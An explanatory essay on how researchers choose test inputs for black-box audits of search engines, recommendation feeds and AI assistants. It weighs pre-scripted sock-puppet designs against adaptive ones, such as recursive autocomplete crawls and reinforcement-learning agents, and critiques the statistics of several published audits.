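# Choosing test inputs for algorithm audits: fixed in advance or generated step by step

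## What an audit input is and when it can be chosen

An algorithm audit is a study in which someone repeatedly submits inputs to an algorithm and infers from the outputs how it behaves. The auditor is usually an outsider, such as an academic, a journalist or a campaign group, and usually has only black-box access, which means they can submit inputs and see outputs but cannot see the code, the model's weights or the company's internal data. Auditors commonly study search engines, advertising systems and recommendation feeds.

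A test input is whatever the auditor presents to the system. It may be a search query, an invented user profile, a single click, or several weeks of clicks. The auditor can choose every input before the system returns anything, or choose each one based on what the system has just returned. Researchers do both, often without mentioning it, and the choice affects what the auditor can discover and how much to trust the result.

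Definitions of an algorithm audit vary. Bandy's *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a systematic review of the field, counts as an audit any empirical study that investigates a public algorithmic system for potentially problematic behaviour, whether or not the researcher submits anything to it. In the legal sense, the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to undergo yearly independent audits, which accounting firms have carried out mainly by inspecting documents and controls. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined four of the first reports and found little testing of what the algorithms do. Meta's auditors, for instance, treated a user's age as reasonably certain if the user had stated it. The paper recommends adding audits that query the system, which are the kind discussed here.

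### From paired testers to platforms

The method descends from the audit study, a field experiment that economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. In a correspondence audit, researchers send employers equivalent résumés, randomly assigning the name Emily to some and Lakisha to others. If the Lakisha résumés draw fewer replies, the name is the likely reason. In an in-person audit, hired testers apply for a job or a mortgage. Two testers always differ in more than their race, so a difference in treatment is harder to attribute to race alone. Testers may also have to answer questions their script doesn't cover, while a résumé stays as the researcher wrote it.

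Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, proposed carrying the method over to internet platforms. Their opening case was SABRE, the American Airlines booking system, which listed the company's own flights ahead of better ones until regulators intervened in 1984. The remedy then was disclosure of the sorting criteria. Sandvig and colleagues doubted that disclosure would be enough for modern platforms, because nobody can tell what a large program will do to people just by reading it; its behaviour depends on the data that go in. They also noted a change of target. Housing researchers tested many landlords in order to estimate discrimination in general, whereas an algorithm audit usually investigates one company. They described five designs:

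- In a code audit, the researcher obtains the algorithm itself and examines it.
- In a noninvasive user audit, people answer questions about their ordinary use of a platform or share records of it, which leaves the platform undisturbed but makes causes hard to establish.
- In a scraping audit, a script sends repeated requests without posing as a user, as when a journalist at *The Atlantic* worked through Netflix's web addresses and counted 76,897 micro-genres of film.
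- In a sock puppet audit, computer programs pose as users, typically through false accounts whose characteristics the researcher controls.
- In a crowdsourced audit, paid or volunteer humans take the place of the programs and hand over what they saw.

Later writers have amended the list. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms* (2021), for example, adds audits through an API, a channel the platform provides for programs to request data. But these lists mostly sort audits by where the data come from, not by when the inputs are chosen. A sock puppet can follow a script written in advance or react to each video as it arrives. Volunteers can run predetermined searches, as in Sandvig and colleagues' example, or browse as they normally would.

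### Why a feed is harder to query than a search engine

For a search engine, the input is simply the query an auditor types, such as "low-calorie dinner", and the output is a page of results. One audit of several search engines used a static list of 62 keywords, each of which was a complete input. Personalisation by location or past searches can also affect the results, but the auditor still chooses every word of the query.

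A video feed has no such list of words. Suppose an auditor opens a new account on a short-video app, lingers on dieting videos and swipes past the rest. The app shows the first video without any request, and the second depends partly on how the account reacted to the first. By the two-hundredth video, the platform is responding to about two hundred pairs of video and reaction. This whole sequence, called the trajectory, is the input. Solarova and colleagues cite research on a similar case, in which TikTok's recommendations pushed eating-disorder videos to vulnerable users within minutes of account creation.

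Auditors of social media therefore plan scenarios rather than queries. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising to minors on TikTok, describes a scenario as a user profile together with a sequence of actions meant to simulate realistic behaviour. Solarova and colleagues use nearly the same description and add that the actions may apply to content the auditor has preselected or to content the platform recommends. An auditor can list the preselected videos beforehand, but not the ones a feed will recommend. In a YouTube study by Hussein and colleagues, automated accounts watched preselected popular videos with a known stance on misinformation, and the researchers then counted how many misinforming videos the site recommended.

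### The contrast in notation

Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan (2022), in *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law*, write A for the algorithm, x for an input and A(x) for the output. Let y_i = A(x_i) be the output of the i-th query, and let the auditor have N queries to spend. In a pre-specified design, the auditor chooses the whole list

x_1, x_2, …, x_N

before seeing y_1. In an interactive design, each input is a function of everything that came before:

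x_i = g(x_1, y_1, …, x_{i−1}, y_{i−1}).

The function g describes how the auditor chooses inputs, whether by a program or on a hunch. A design is pre-specified if g does not depend on the outputs. Choosing inputs at random does not make a design interactive. For example, in random sampling, the baseline method in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024), the auditor could draw every query before sending any.

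A feed needs a little more, since its output depends on history. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), a study of how users adapt their behaviour to influence what they will see later, has a convenient model. Let Z_t be the item on screen at step t, B_t the user's reaction to it, and H_t the history of all such pairs up to that point. With u added for the account's attributes, such as declared age and country, the loop has two halves:

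platform: Z_{t+1} = A(u, H_t)

account: B_t drawn from π(Z_t).

In the original model, A is what the user believes the platform does, but an auditor uses A to mean what the platform actually does. A real feed also varies with new uploads, other people's activity and chance, so the same history may not produce the same next video.

The symbol π is the behaviour rule, which specifies how an account acts on each item. For the dieting account, the rule might be to watch a video to the end if it is about dieting and otherwise swipe after two seconds. An auditor can write that rule before the account exists, but the actions depend on which videos the platform shows. Suppose two new accounts follow the rule. One gets a recipe, a dieting video and a football clip, so it swipes, watches and swipes. The other gets two dieting videos and a dog video, so it watches, watches and swipes. The same rule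 has produced different inputs, which give the platform a basis for treating the accounts differently from the fourth video on.

The auditor could instead fix the actions themselves, such as watching items 1, 4 and 7 and swiping past the others, whatever they show. That input is fixed, but it is nearly useless here because such an account expresses no interest in dieting. So on a feed, "fixed in advance" can mean that either the actions or the rule for choosing them is fixed. An audit with a fixed rule counts as interactive under the strict definition, even though the auditor leaves no choices for later.

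### What can respond to the results

For any audit, it helps to ask which parts can change once results come in. The dieting example includes a fixed and a responsive version of each part.

| Part of the audit | Fixed | Responsive |
|---|---|---|
| The account's next action | Watch 50 dieting videos from a list | Linger on whichever dieting videos the feed supplies |
| The auditor's next test | Run accounts with declared ages of 15, 20 and 30, as planned | See a surge at 15, then open accounts aged 14 and 16 |
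| The research question | Does lingering bring more dieting videos? | Notice fasting challenges in the feed and study those instead |

Responsive actions are now easy to automate. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), a language model operates each sock puppet according to an assigned persona. For each tweet in the feed, the model chooses to either like it, follow its author, read the replies, or ignore it. Each tweet goes to the model in a separate call with no record of earlier actions, so the set-up matches π(Z_t) almost exactly. The prompt requires at least one active response in every five tweets, but the model can't keep count across calls, so the requirement can only make active responses more likely.

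*AutoLike* (2025) goes further and lets the rule itself change. It uses a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns from rewards which actions work, to steer a TikTok feed towards a chosen kind of content. Under one available policy, the agent takes a random action some fraction of the time and otherwise takes the action with the highest expected reward on the evidence so far. The model's instructions in the persona audit stay the same from the first tweet to the last, whereas in AutoLike earlier events change how the account would treat the same video later. In effect, the software chooses the auditor's next test while the same account is still in use.

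The research question can also depend on what the system does, in which case an audit may start without a plan. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) studies cases in which ordinary users notice harmful behaviour while using a platform and start to investigate it. On Booking.com, users who had not set out to audit the rating formula noticed that the site seemed to inflate low review scores. They tested this by submitting varied scores, then used their own reviews to warn others.

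These parts can be chosen at different times. Solarova and colleagues propose checking whether a platform profiles minors for advertising by running two groups of accounts, one aged 14 to 17 and the other 18 to 25, with the same spread of interests, for perhaps 20 days at up to an hour a day. The question, the comparison and the measure are settled at the start, but the accounts interact with whatever the platform serves them, so neither "fixed" nor "interactive" alone describes the audit.

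### Checking a condition or building a model

Le Merrer and colleagues drew an earlier version of the contrast, with names from police work. A "Bobby" audit is like a constable on the beat looking for badly parked cars. The auditor starts from a precise condition and checks whether the algorithm ever breaks it. If a flight-search site declares that it ranks flights by price, the condition is that for any two flights f_i and f_j in the results,

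if i ≤ j, then cost(f_i) ≤ cost(f_j).

A single more expensive flight listed above a cheaper one proves a violation, and the audit stops. If no violation turns up, the auditor learns less, because most systems have too many possible inputs to test them all. Le Merrer and colleagues say that N queries without a violation typically mean a violation rate below 1/N. That is somewhat optimistic as a guarantee, since the usual 95% upper bound after 300 random queries without a violation is about 1 in 100 rather than 1 in 300.

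Some rules are also hard to write as logical conditions. A ban on showing advertisements to children under nine translates easily into logic, but a ban on showing them shocking videos does not, because somebody has to decide what is shocking.

A "Sherlock" audit suits cases where no such condition exists. The auditor crafts an input, records the output, uses the pair to improve a local imitation of the algorithm, called a surrogate, and repeats until the query budget runs out. The auditor then analyzes the surrogate. If the flight site promises only "relevance", the auditor might collect many rankings and work out how far price, duration, layovers and airline explain the order. For the dieting account, the surrogate could be a curve relating seconds of lingering to the share of dieting videos in the next hour's feed. This approach requires more queries and human work, and a critic can always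 object that the surrogate doesn't match the real system.

A Bobby auditor checks whether an algorithm breaks a stated rule, while a Sherlock auditor tries to learn how it works. This distinction only loosely matches the one between fixed and interactive inputs. LIME, which Le Merrer and colleagues count as a Sherlock method, explains a model's decision about one case by querying the model on random variations of that case. The auditor could generate all of those variations before seeing any answers. And a Bobby auditor can choose inputs interactively, by following up suspicious results.

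### What an audit can claim

That aim determines how much evidence an audit needs. In *How to investigate algorithmic-driven risks in online platforms and search engines?*, Panigutti, Fano Yela and colleagues (2025) sort audits by purpose: uncovering unknown risks, reverse-engineering the algorithm, examining the interface, and measuring a risk. These purposes involve three different claims that people often conflate: that a harm can occur, how common it is, and what causes it.

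One trajectory is enough to show that a harm can occur. If the dieting account receives a video promoting starvation and the auditor records it, the platform cannot reply that this never happens. This holds whether the auditor planned the account's behaviour or improvised it.

Frequency is much harder to measure. Suppose 30 of 100 sock puppets receive such videos. That 30% is a rate for accounts the auditor built, and it can't be applied to teenagers until someone shows that teenagers behave like those accounts. Records from real users are better evidence of frequency, but Harpenau, Abbasi and Wiewiorra (2025), in *A cross-domain framework for auditing algorithms*, point out that the people willing to share their data may not be representative. They add that such records rarely support claims about cause, because users differ in many ways the researcher does not observe.

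A causal claim requires a comparison. In an example from Panigutti and colleagues that fits the dieting account well, the treatment is the time a user spends on a video, and the outcome is the number of harmful videos the platform then recommends. The user's existing interests are a confounder, since they could drive both. An auditor using sock puppets can remove that confounder by running an identical control account that also swipes past dieting videos. To support the causal claim, the two feeds must differ by more than the feeds of two identically treated accounts would.

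Even so, such a comparison measures the effect of the whole behaviour rule, in this case the habit of lingering on dieting videos. An account that lingers gets more dieting videos, so it lingers more often and gets more still. By the end of a week the two accounts differ by hundreds of actions, many of them reactions to videos that the control account never received. To measure the effect of a single lingering view, the auditor would have to hold the rest of the trajectory fixed, but on a live feed the platform chooses which videos appear.

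## The case for fixing inputs in advance

Records of real users rarely show whether a platform pushed a video or the user went looking for it. Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues (2022), in *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?*, avoid this problem by scripting what every account watches, so two accounts can differ in taste only where the script makes them differ. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), a study of account visibility on Twitter, similarly explains that researchers can study what the algorithm does by default because users' own activity doesn't obscure the results.

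Fixing the comparison beforehand also tells the auditor how likely a false alarm is. Suppose an auditor plans to compare the feeds of accounts aged 15 and 30, and will report a difference only if chance would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. If the platform ignores age, the risk of a false alarm is about 5%. Now suppose the auditor collects the data first and then tries twenty comparisons, by gender, time of day, topic and so on. Even if the platform ignores all of these, the chance that at least one looks significant is

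1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%,

assuming the comparisons are independent. This can happen to an honest auditor, since someone who expects to find harm will tend to stop looking once a harmful result appears. A plan written beforehand removes that freedom. It also lets a critic compare the published result with what the auditor set out to do, and run the same script again, although *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) puts the work of one such rerun at about nine person-months and reports that the situation had changed a good deal in three years.

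### A scripted audit of a feed, step by step

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a video app treats teenagers differently from adults. A scripted sock-puppet audit would go roughly like this:

1. Narrow the question until accounts can answer it. "Does the app harm teenagers?" is too broad. "Do new accounts with a stated age of 15 receive different videos from new accounts with a stated age of 30?" will do.
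2. Vary one factor, here the stated age, and choose a measure, here the share of videos that two accounts have in common.
3. Open several accounts of each age that match in everything else, including device, language, location and sign-up date.
4. Write the script. Every account opens the app at six in the evening, watches dieting videos to the end, swipes past everything else after two seconds, and stops after 200 videos.
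5. Run all the accounts at the same time, because new uploads change what the app has to offer.
6. Compare accounts of different ages, then compare accounts of the same age to see how much their feeds differ anyway.

The second half of step 6 is easy to skip, and it changes the answer. Say a 15-year-old account and a 30-year-old account share 55% of their videos. It is tempting to conclude that age changed the other 45%. But two 15-year-old accounts that followed the same script at the same time share only 70%. Their feeds differ by 30 points for reasons the auditor doesn't control, such as random variation or a feature the company is trying out on some users. Those 30 points are the noise baseline, and the auditor credits age only with what exceeds it:

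45 − 30 = 15 percentage points.

Those 15 points could still be luck, particularly with few accounts. If the auditor assigned the ages at random, they can check this by ignoring the ages, splitting the accounts into two equal groups in every possible way, and calculating the same gap for each split. With n accounts of each age, there are ½ · C(2n, n) splits, where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to pick n accounts out of 2n. If age makes no difference, the real split is no more likely than any other to show the largest gap. With three accounts of each age, there are only 10 splits, so the real one would show the largest gap by chance one time in ten. With four of each, there are 35 splits, and the chance falls to about 3%. An auditor using this test therefore needs at least eight accounts to meet the usual 5% standard, and can work that out before opening any of them.

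The accounts also need to be free of history from earlier runs. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), a YouTube audit conducted from Kyrgyzstan, used each sock puppet only once so that no run could affect a later one.

### Controls for a list of queries

In *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017) developed many of the controls that later search engine audits use. They first published the study in 2013, based on searches from 2012 and 2013. Their list had 120 queries, mostly from Google's annual list of popular searches, with ten health topics from the medical site WebMD.

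Two people who search for the same words can get different pages for reasons unrelated to who they are. The search engine may have updated its index between the two searches, or its data centres may hold slightly different copies. It may also place the two people in different cities. To control for these differences, Hannák and colleagues had all accounts send the same query at the same moment, from the same block of network addresses, to the same Google data centre.

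Earlier searches can also affect later results. When the researchers searched for "hawaii" from Boston and then immediately for "urban outfitters", a clothing chain, Google added results about the chain in Hawaii. To measure this carry-over, they ran pairs of queries in one browser and only the second query in another, varying the wait between the two queries in each pair. The effect disappeared after ten minutes, so they waited eleven between queries. At that pace, the full list of 120 queries takes 22 hours and barely fits into a day.

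To measure noise, the researchers ran one account in duplicate. The gender test, for example, used two female accounts, one male account and one marked "other". Any difference between the two female accounts had to be noise, so the researchers looked for differences larger than that.

They used the list in two ways. In the first, 200 Google users and 100 Bing users, recruited through Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, each ran the same 80 searches, and two fresh accounts repeated every search at the same time. On Google, a real user's result differed from a fresh account's 11.7 percentage points more often than the two fresh accounts' results differed from each other. On Bing, the gap was 15.8 points. This is the same subtraction as in the dieting example.

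The second use was to find out what causes the personalisation, with invented accounts that each differed in one feature. Only being logged in and the computer's location changed the results by more than the noise. Stated age and gender had no measurable effect, nor did the choice of browser or a month of searching, clicking and browsing in the style of a particular demographic group. These null results are informative because the noise baseline was low enough for a real effect to show. But they apply only to those 120 queries and to search engines as they were in 2012 and 2013, and an account with a month of automated history may give an engine much less information than a person's account does.

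Ulloa, Makhortykh and Urman (2021), in *Scaling up Search Engine Audits*, extended the approach to eight search engines and hundreds of automated browsers. All the browsers start a new search together every seven minutes. After each search, the software deletes cookies and other stored data to keep one search from affecting the next. They also give the same task to several machines with different network addresses, because engines return varying results even to identically configured browsers, and using a single machine would hide that variation. They acknowledge that recruited volunteers behave more realistically, but researchers have trouble controlling exactly when and where volunteers search.

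### Adding one feature at a time

Testing features separately doesn't show what they do together. In *Digital Gatekeeping*, Damião, Reis and colleagues (2025) added features to their automated browsers in stages. They wrote 27 queries about the Israel-Palestine conflict and 27 general ones, such as "how to tie a tie", and ran them on Google, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo. In the first stage, the browsers differed only in location: Israel, Saudi Arabia, Brazil or New York. In the second, each also used the main language of its location. In the third, each had also visited 20 local news pages before searching, either about the conflict or about topics such as films and recipes.

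To compare two lists of results, S and T, they used a measure that gives the most weight to the top of the page:

D = 1 − (1 − p) · Σ p^(d−1) · |S_{1:d} ∩ T_{1:d}| / d, with p = 0.7.

For each depth d, the fraction is the share of the top d results that the two lists have in common. D is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with nothing in common. It is 0.3 if two lists differ only in the order of their first two results, and about 0.002 if they differ only in the order of the ninth and tenth.

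Results differed more between browsers in different places than between browsers in the same place (the noise baseline), and the gap was larger for queries about the conflict. Adding language widened the differences, and adding browsing history widened them again. But on the ten conflict queries used in all three stages, the increase between stages was statistically significant only for Google.

Working in stages keeps the audit manageable, because four locations, four languages and three kinds of history would make 48 combinations, each of which needs duplicates. But it also meant that Damião and colleagues measured the effect of history only in accounts whose location and language matched, and learned nothing about combinations such as a Hebrew-language browser in Brazil.

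Their third stage was also less fixed than it looks. To save time, they cut the list to the ten queries for which location had mattered least so far, which they considered a conservative choice. But queries picked for unusually small differences will tend to show larger ones when measured again, purely by chance, and that increase could be mistaken for an effect of browsing history. The safer comparison is with the accounts without any history that the researchers ran alongside the third stage.

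### Scripts on recommendation feeds

Haroon and colleagues ran 100,000 scripted sock puppets on YouTube. Each belonged to one of five political categories, from left to right, and was trained by watching 100 videos drawn at random from its category, for 30 seconds each. YouTube's recommendations could not alter this training. The script then recorded the homepage, opened a video from a prepared list, and followed the "up next" recommendation as many as 20 times. In this last step, only the rule of following the recommendation was fixed in advance, because YouTube chose the videos.

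The researchers scored each video from −1 (left) to +1 (right) according to which politicians and other partisan figures the people who had tweeted it followed. The median homepage recommendation scored −0.25 for left accounts, 0.29 for right accounts and −0.04 for comparison accounts trained on centrist videos. The starting video, rather than the account's history, could have tilted the "up next" trail, so Haroon and colleagues also examined trails that began with a centrist video. The tilt in those trails was smaller but still present.

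With so many accounts, random noise is a minor worry, and the harder problem is deciding which differences matter. The 2022 preprint reported that the average score of right-wing videos shown to right accounts rose from 0.78 to 0.83 along the trail, and called this radicalisation. The journal version, *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023), reports no meaningful increase in ideological extremity. It finds that partisan accounts receive videos that suit their politics, and that further along the trail a growing share comes from extremist, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic channels, most clearly for right-leaning accounts. The study apparently didn't fix how large a shift counts as radicalisation, even though its inputs were fixed throughout. The 30-second viewing time was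 also an assumption about users, and such settings can affect results.

*The DSA's Blind Spot* used far fewer accounts but matched them more closely. Each pair had one TikTok account for a 16- or 17-year-old and one for a 20- or 21-year-old, with the same gender, apparent location in Germany and interest. Both accounts used the app at the same time for an hour a day over ten days in December 2025. A language model judged whether each video fitted the account's interest. The account watched matching videos to the end, liked them and bookmarked them, and skipped the rest.

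TikTok showed the six accounts in the final analysis 7,095 videos, of which 1,346 contained advertising. For each account, the researchers calculated the share of advertising that matched its interest, then subtracted the share on the same topic among advertising shown to other accounts of the same age, because some topics are common on TikTok. For example, the minor interested in beauty received 148 promotional posts for which nobody had paid TikTok directly, such as influencers' brand deals, and 136 of them (92%) were about beauty. For the other two minors, the figure was 5 out of 89 (6%), which leaves an effect of 86 percentage points. The effects for the minors interested in fitness and gaming were 84 and 93 points.

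That baseline corrects for a topic's popularity, but it can't show how much two identical accounts would have diverged, because there was only one account for each combination of age and interest. The significance tests also treat every advertisement as independent evidence, even though all 148 came from one feed that a chance event early on could have shaped. Chance is still unlikely to explain gaps of more than 80 points in all three minors.

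The audit's other main result, that TikTok doesn't target minors with the advertising it sells itself, has weaker support. The three minors received only 28 such advertisements between them, against more than 500 for the adults. For the gaming minor, 3 out of 7 matched the account's interest, compared with 2 out of 21 for the other minors, a statistically significant difference at the 5% level. The researchers disregarded it because the numbers were so small. They also dropped a fourth pair of accounts, interested in politics, because their software and the human checkers had trouble classifying its videos. Both decisions are reasonable, but the researchers made them after collecting the data. A plan written beforehand could have set a minimum number of advertisements and a minimum classification accuracy.

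### Turning a broad risk into a test

Laws rarely contain a question specific enough for an auditor to test with accounts. The DSA, for example, requires the largest platforms to assess risks as broad as harm to mental well-being. In *Auditing Recommender Systems*, Meßmer and Degeling (2023) propose a way to get from such a risk to a measurement. The auditor studies the platform and assembles a group that includes researchers, users and representatives of the people at risk. The group writes scenarios, decides which matter most, and then chooses and carries out measurements. It evaluates the results in a report that lets others repeat the work.

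A scenario specifies who is affected, what is distinctive about them, what harm they suffer, how the platform is involved, and what the wider effect on society might be. In one of Meßmer and Degeling's examples, a person in their early twenties is going through a personal crisis, TikTok's main feed shows them too many videos about self-harm, and this could worsen the mental health crisis among young adults. A sock-puppet test of this scenario could use accounts aged 18 to 25 that scroll for an hour a day, pause on videos about depression and search for related topics. Auditors have to define which videos count and how much exposure is "excessive" before the test starts. Meßmer and Degeling note that such a test can show how quickly the feed adapts but provides little evidence of whether anyone is worse off, so they suggest surveying users as well.

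Auditors will have more scenarios than they can test. Meßmer and Degeling sort scenarios into high and normal priority by how many people are affected, whether the harm is reversible, and whether remedies exist. A false medical advertisement that leads a few people to poison themselves gets high priority because the harm can't be undone. They don't use the common method of multiplying probability by severity because they consider it too subjective to put a number on something like lost self-esteem. After sorting the scenarios, they rank the possible measurements by how much of the scenario each would detect and how difficult each would be.

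### What registering a plan does and doesn't prevent

A plan constrains an auditor only if outsiders can tell that it came before the results. In pre-registration, a researcher publishes the questions, hypotheses and planned calculations before collecting the data. Pitenin (2026), *Invisible to the Machine*, did this for an audit of the restaurants, cafés and bars that AI assistants recommend in two areas of Bali. The precaution was warranted because Norly, the company that funded and conducted the study, sells tools to hospitality businesses that want to be visible to AI systems.

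Pitenin froze a list of 96 queries after a pilot of 544 runs, and left the pilot out of the final statistics. The list combined eight types of customer, such as a couple planning a date, with six wordings and two areas. Four assistants answered these queries 2,208 times over seven days. Pitenin compared the answers with a list of 4,776 venues and found that the assistants had never recommended 85.6% of them.

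One registered hypothesis was that assistants favour venues listed in an open database run by the company Foursquare. A preliminary analysis seemed to confirm it, with an odds ratio of 1.70, meaning that the odds of a recommendation were 1.7 times as high for listed venues as for otherwise similar unlisted ones. But the software that matched names in the answers to venues on the list made more mistakes for venues that weren't on Foursquare. After Pitenin fixed the matching, the odds ratio was 0.84, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 1.13. The interval includes 1, the value for no association, so the corrected analysis no longer supported the hypothesis.

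For example, suppose there are 100 listed and 100 unlisted venues, and the assistants recommend 20 of each. If the software misses 2 of those listed venues and 8 of those unlisted ones, the auditor counts 18 and 12. The odds ratio is (18/82) / (12/88) ≈ 1.6, even though the assistants treated both groups alike.

Fixing the queries, hypotheses and statistical model in advance did not prevent this error, and rerunning the same faulty software would have reproduced it. Pitenin caught it by checking samples of the software's output, as the registered plan required. The plan required 95% accuracy in this check but did not define how to measure it. Of the individual venue names the software extracted, 97.6% were correct, but it handled only 84.0% of whole answers without any mistake, or 91.5% after repairs. It therefore met the threshold for venue names but not for whole answers.

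A different error reached the main analysis. Venues with listed opening hours appeared less likely to be recommended (odds ratio 0.54). Pitenin traced this to 70 venues that had been added to the list only because an assistant had mentioned them. The lookup had failed to request their opening hours. The study also left three registered hypotheses untested and replaced one statistical model that wouldn't run properly. Registration lets readers see and judge such departures. In the Foursquare case, the correction is easier to trust because it removed a result that would have suited the funder.

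### Harms the script's author didn't think of

The main objection to fixing inputs in advance is that auditors find only what they thought to look for when they wrote the script. An auditor who counts dieting videos won't count the gambling promotions in the same feed. And if every account lingers on dieting videos, the audit can't show how the app responds to someone who lingers on videos about loneliness.

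Defenders of fixed inputs answer that auditors should explore before they fix the inputs. *The DSA's Blind Spot* reviewed TikTok's advertising rules and about 50 videos by 15 influencers before opening any accounts, and found that some creators promoted products without using TikTok's disclosure label. The audit therefore included a category for undisclosed advertising, which showed the strongest targeting. Damião and colleagues got their conflict topics from an association of investigative journalists, and other auditors collect queries from users. Meßmer and Degeling want users involved partly to detect risks that "are not already thought of".

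A scripted audit can also turn up unexpected results, because identical accounts should get similar results and an odd one stands out. Hannák and colleagues had not planned to test for location errors, but they noticed that 9 of the 22 machines they had rented in an Amazon data centre in Virginia were getting links to British websites. Google had apparently concluded that those machines were in the United Kingdom.

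Saving everything the platform returns helps as well. An auditor who later hears about gambling promotions can search the stored feeds for them, treat whatever turns up as a lead, and test it in a new audit with its own plan. But the stored feeds contain only what the platform showed the scripted accounts. If no account lingered on videos about loneliness, the records can't show what would have followed. An auditor would have to test that directly, and can't do so under a fully fixed plan when the first hint appears.

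## The case for software that responds to the platform

An account that can only like or skip can react to 200 videos in 2^200 ways, or about 10^60. This count leaves out how long the account watches, what age it declares and which videos it is reacting to. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* describes the input space of a personalised feed as every trajectory a user could take, and concludes that nobody can search it exhaustively. Even the 100,000 scripted accounts that Haroon and colleagues ran on YouTube cover a negligible part of that space.

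Responsive software can't cover it either, but it can concentrate on sequences that express a consistent interest. As with the dieting account, nobody can write these out beforehand. Some harms may also appear only after a particular exchange between the account and the app. Suppose the app shows a new account ordinary dieting videos, moves on to extreme diets only if the account watches those videos to the end, and shows videos promoting starvation only if it watches the extreme diets too. A script of random likes and skips will rarely reach the starvation videos, whereas an account that lingers on anything about dieting will reach them quickly.

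Searching for starvation videos directly would show that they exist, but not that the feed recommends them. The auditor would also have to know which words to search for, and some people on TikTok label self-harm videos with abbreviated or misspelt hashtags.

### Following a search engine's suggestions

Search suggestions are the simplest case, because the platform's output can serve as the next input. Robertson, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing Autocomplete*, used a method called recursive algorithm interrogation, in which a program keeps applying the same step to its own results:

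1. Submit a root query, such as a politician's name, and record the suggestions, of which there are usually up to ten.
2. Submit each suggestion as a new query and record what comes back.
3. Repeat, level by level, until the search reaches a set depth or the suggestions run out.
4. Remove branches that have nothing to do with the root query.

The auditor writes the rule in advance, but the queries depend on the search engine's answers. The researchers' software package, *suggests*, waits about a second between queries because search engines block anyone who goes faster. Its documentation shows why step 4 matters. In a crawl four levels deep that started from "abortion", one of the first suggestions was "abortion movie". The program later looked up trailers for the film *Unplanned*, and then "cast of unplanned wedding".

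Haak and Schaer (2022), in *Auditing Search Query Suggestion Bias Through Recursive Algorithm Interrogation*, used the method to look for bias in Google's search suggestions about 55 German politicians. They widened the first level by also submitting each name followed by each letter from a to z, which can produce up to 270 suggestions instead of ten, and followed suggestions to a depth of eight. Over two days in February 2022 they collected 21,407 suggestions, of which 8,899 were distinct after they removed the politicians' names.

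One of their trees shows what a list of names would miss. For one minister, the suggestion "address" led to "address private", which led to a suggestion naming a particular town. Someone who only accepted suggestions would have been searching for the minister's home within a few clicks.

Haak and Schaer pruned each tree by removing any suggestion that no longer contained the politician's name, along with everything below it. For example, searching for the minister Volker Wissing brings up "wissing", which is also a place, and the suggestions below it are about the place. This rule removed only 210 distinct suggestions. It didn't work for Gerd Müller, a former minister who shares his name with a much more famous footballer, because the footballer's suggestions contain the right name. Haak and Schaer had to drop that tree by hand, which removed another 610 suggestions. The rule can also remove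 too much. It discarded "e-car taxes" from one politician's tree, although a voter interested in her policies might well have clicked on it.

It is less clear how much the recursion contributed. If every query returned ten new suggestions, the eighth level of a single tree would hold 100 million. The average tree had 307 distinct suggestions, and up to 270 of them could have come from the 27 queries that used names with added letters, which an auditor can write out for each politician before seeing any results. Haak and Schaer don't break their total down by depth, so much of their data could have come from the fixed part of the design.

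### Whether deeper suggestions were more biased

Haak and Schaer expected that looking beyond the first ten suggestions might reveal more bias, or different bias. They compared their study with *An Investigation of Biases in Web Search Engine Query Suggestions* (2019), for which Bonart, Samokhina and colleagues submitted the names of 629 members of the German parliament to Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo twice a day for four months in 2017, without following any of the suggestions. Both studies sorted suggestions by meaning into political, personal and location groups and tested whether the shares differed by gender, party and other attributes.

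Bonart and colleagues found that men received 2.4 percentage points fewer personal suggestions than women. Together, the attributes they tested explained only about 6% of the variation in personal suggestions, and they found no significant pattern in political suggestions. Haak and Schaer found a different bias from earlier work, but not a stronger one. Women received a larger share of political suggestions than men (p = 0.045) and a smaller share of locations (p = 0.022), with no significant difference in personal suggestions. Current ministers also had more political and fewer personal suggestions, while former ministers had more personal ones.

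Haak and Schaer describe the gender result as the opposite of earlier findings, and suggest that bias near the root may differ from bias deeper down. The evidence for that is thin. Bonart and colleagues had found no significant gender difference in political suggestions, so the new result is not the opposite of theirs. The three shares add up to 100%, so if women get a smaller share of locations, they must get a larger share of something else. A p-value of 0.045 would not be significant after a standard correction for even two comparisons, and Haak and Schaer tested gender, age, party and political role against several outcomes.

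The two studies differ in more than depth. Haak and Schaer looked at 55 leading politicians in 2022, while Bonart and colleagues looked at nearly a whole parliament in 2017. Only Haak and Schaer included suggestions of several words. A cleaner test of the effect of depth would compare the first ten suggestions with the rest of the tree in a single crawl.

A larger crawl comes closer to that. In *Assessing Bias in Search Query Suggestions*, Bruns (2025) summarises a talk by Haak on 352 US politicians and about 47,000 distinct suggestions from Google and Bing. The researchers had a language model repeatedly judge which of two suggestions was more biased, then built a ranking from its answers. Haak and Kreutz (2024) had used the same approach, with a scoring system borrowed from chess, in *Investigating Bias in Political Search Query Suggestions by Relative Comparison with LLMs*. On both search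 engines, biased suggestions tended to appear further down the order, which supports looking beyond the top ten. But this crawl also added the letters a to z to each name, so the finding may support using a longer fixed list as much as it supports following suggestions.

### Learning which actions steer a feed

An auditor studying a feed has to choose how the test account reacts to posts, and may not know which reactions affect what the feed shows next. The reinforcement-learning agent in *AutoLike* tries to learn which reactions bring more of the auditor's chosen topic.

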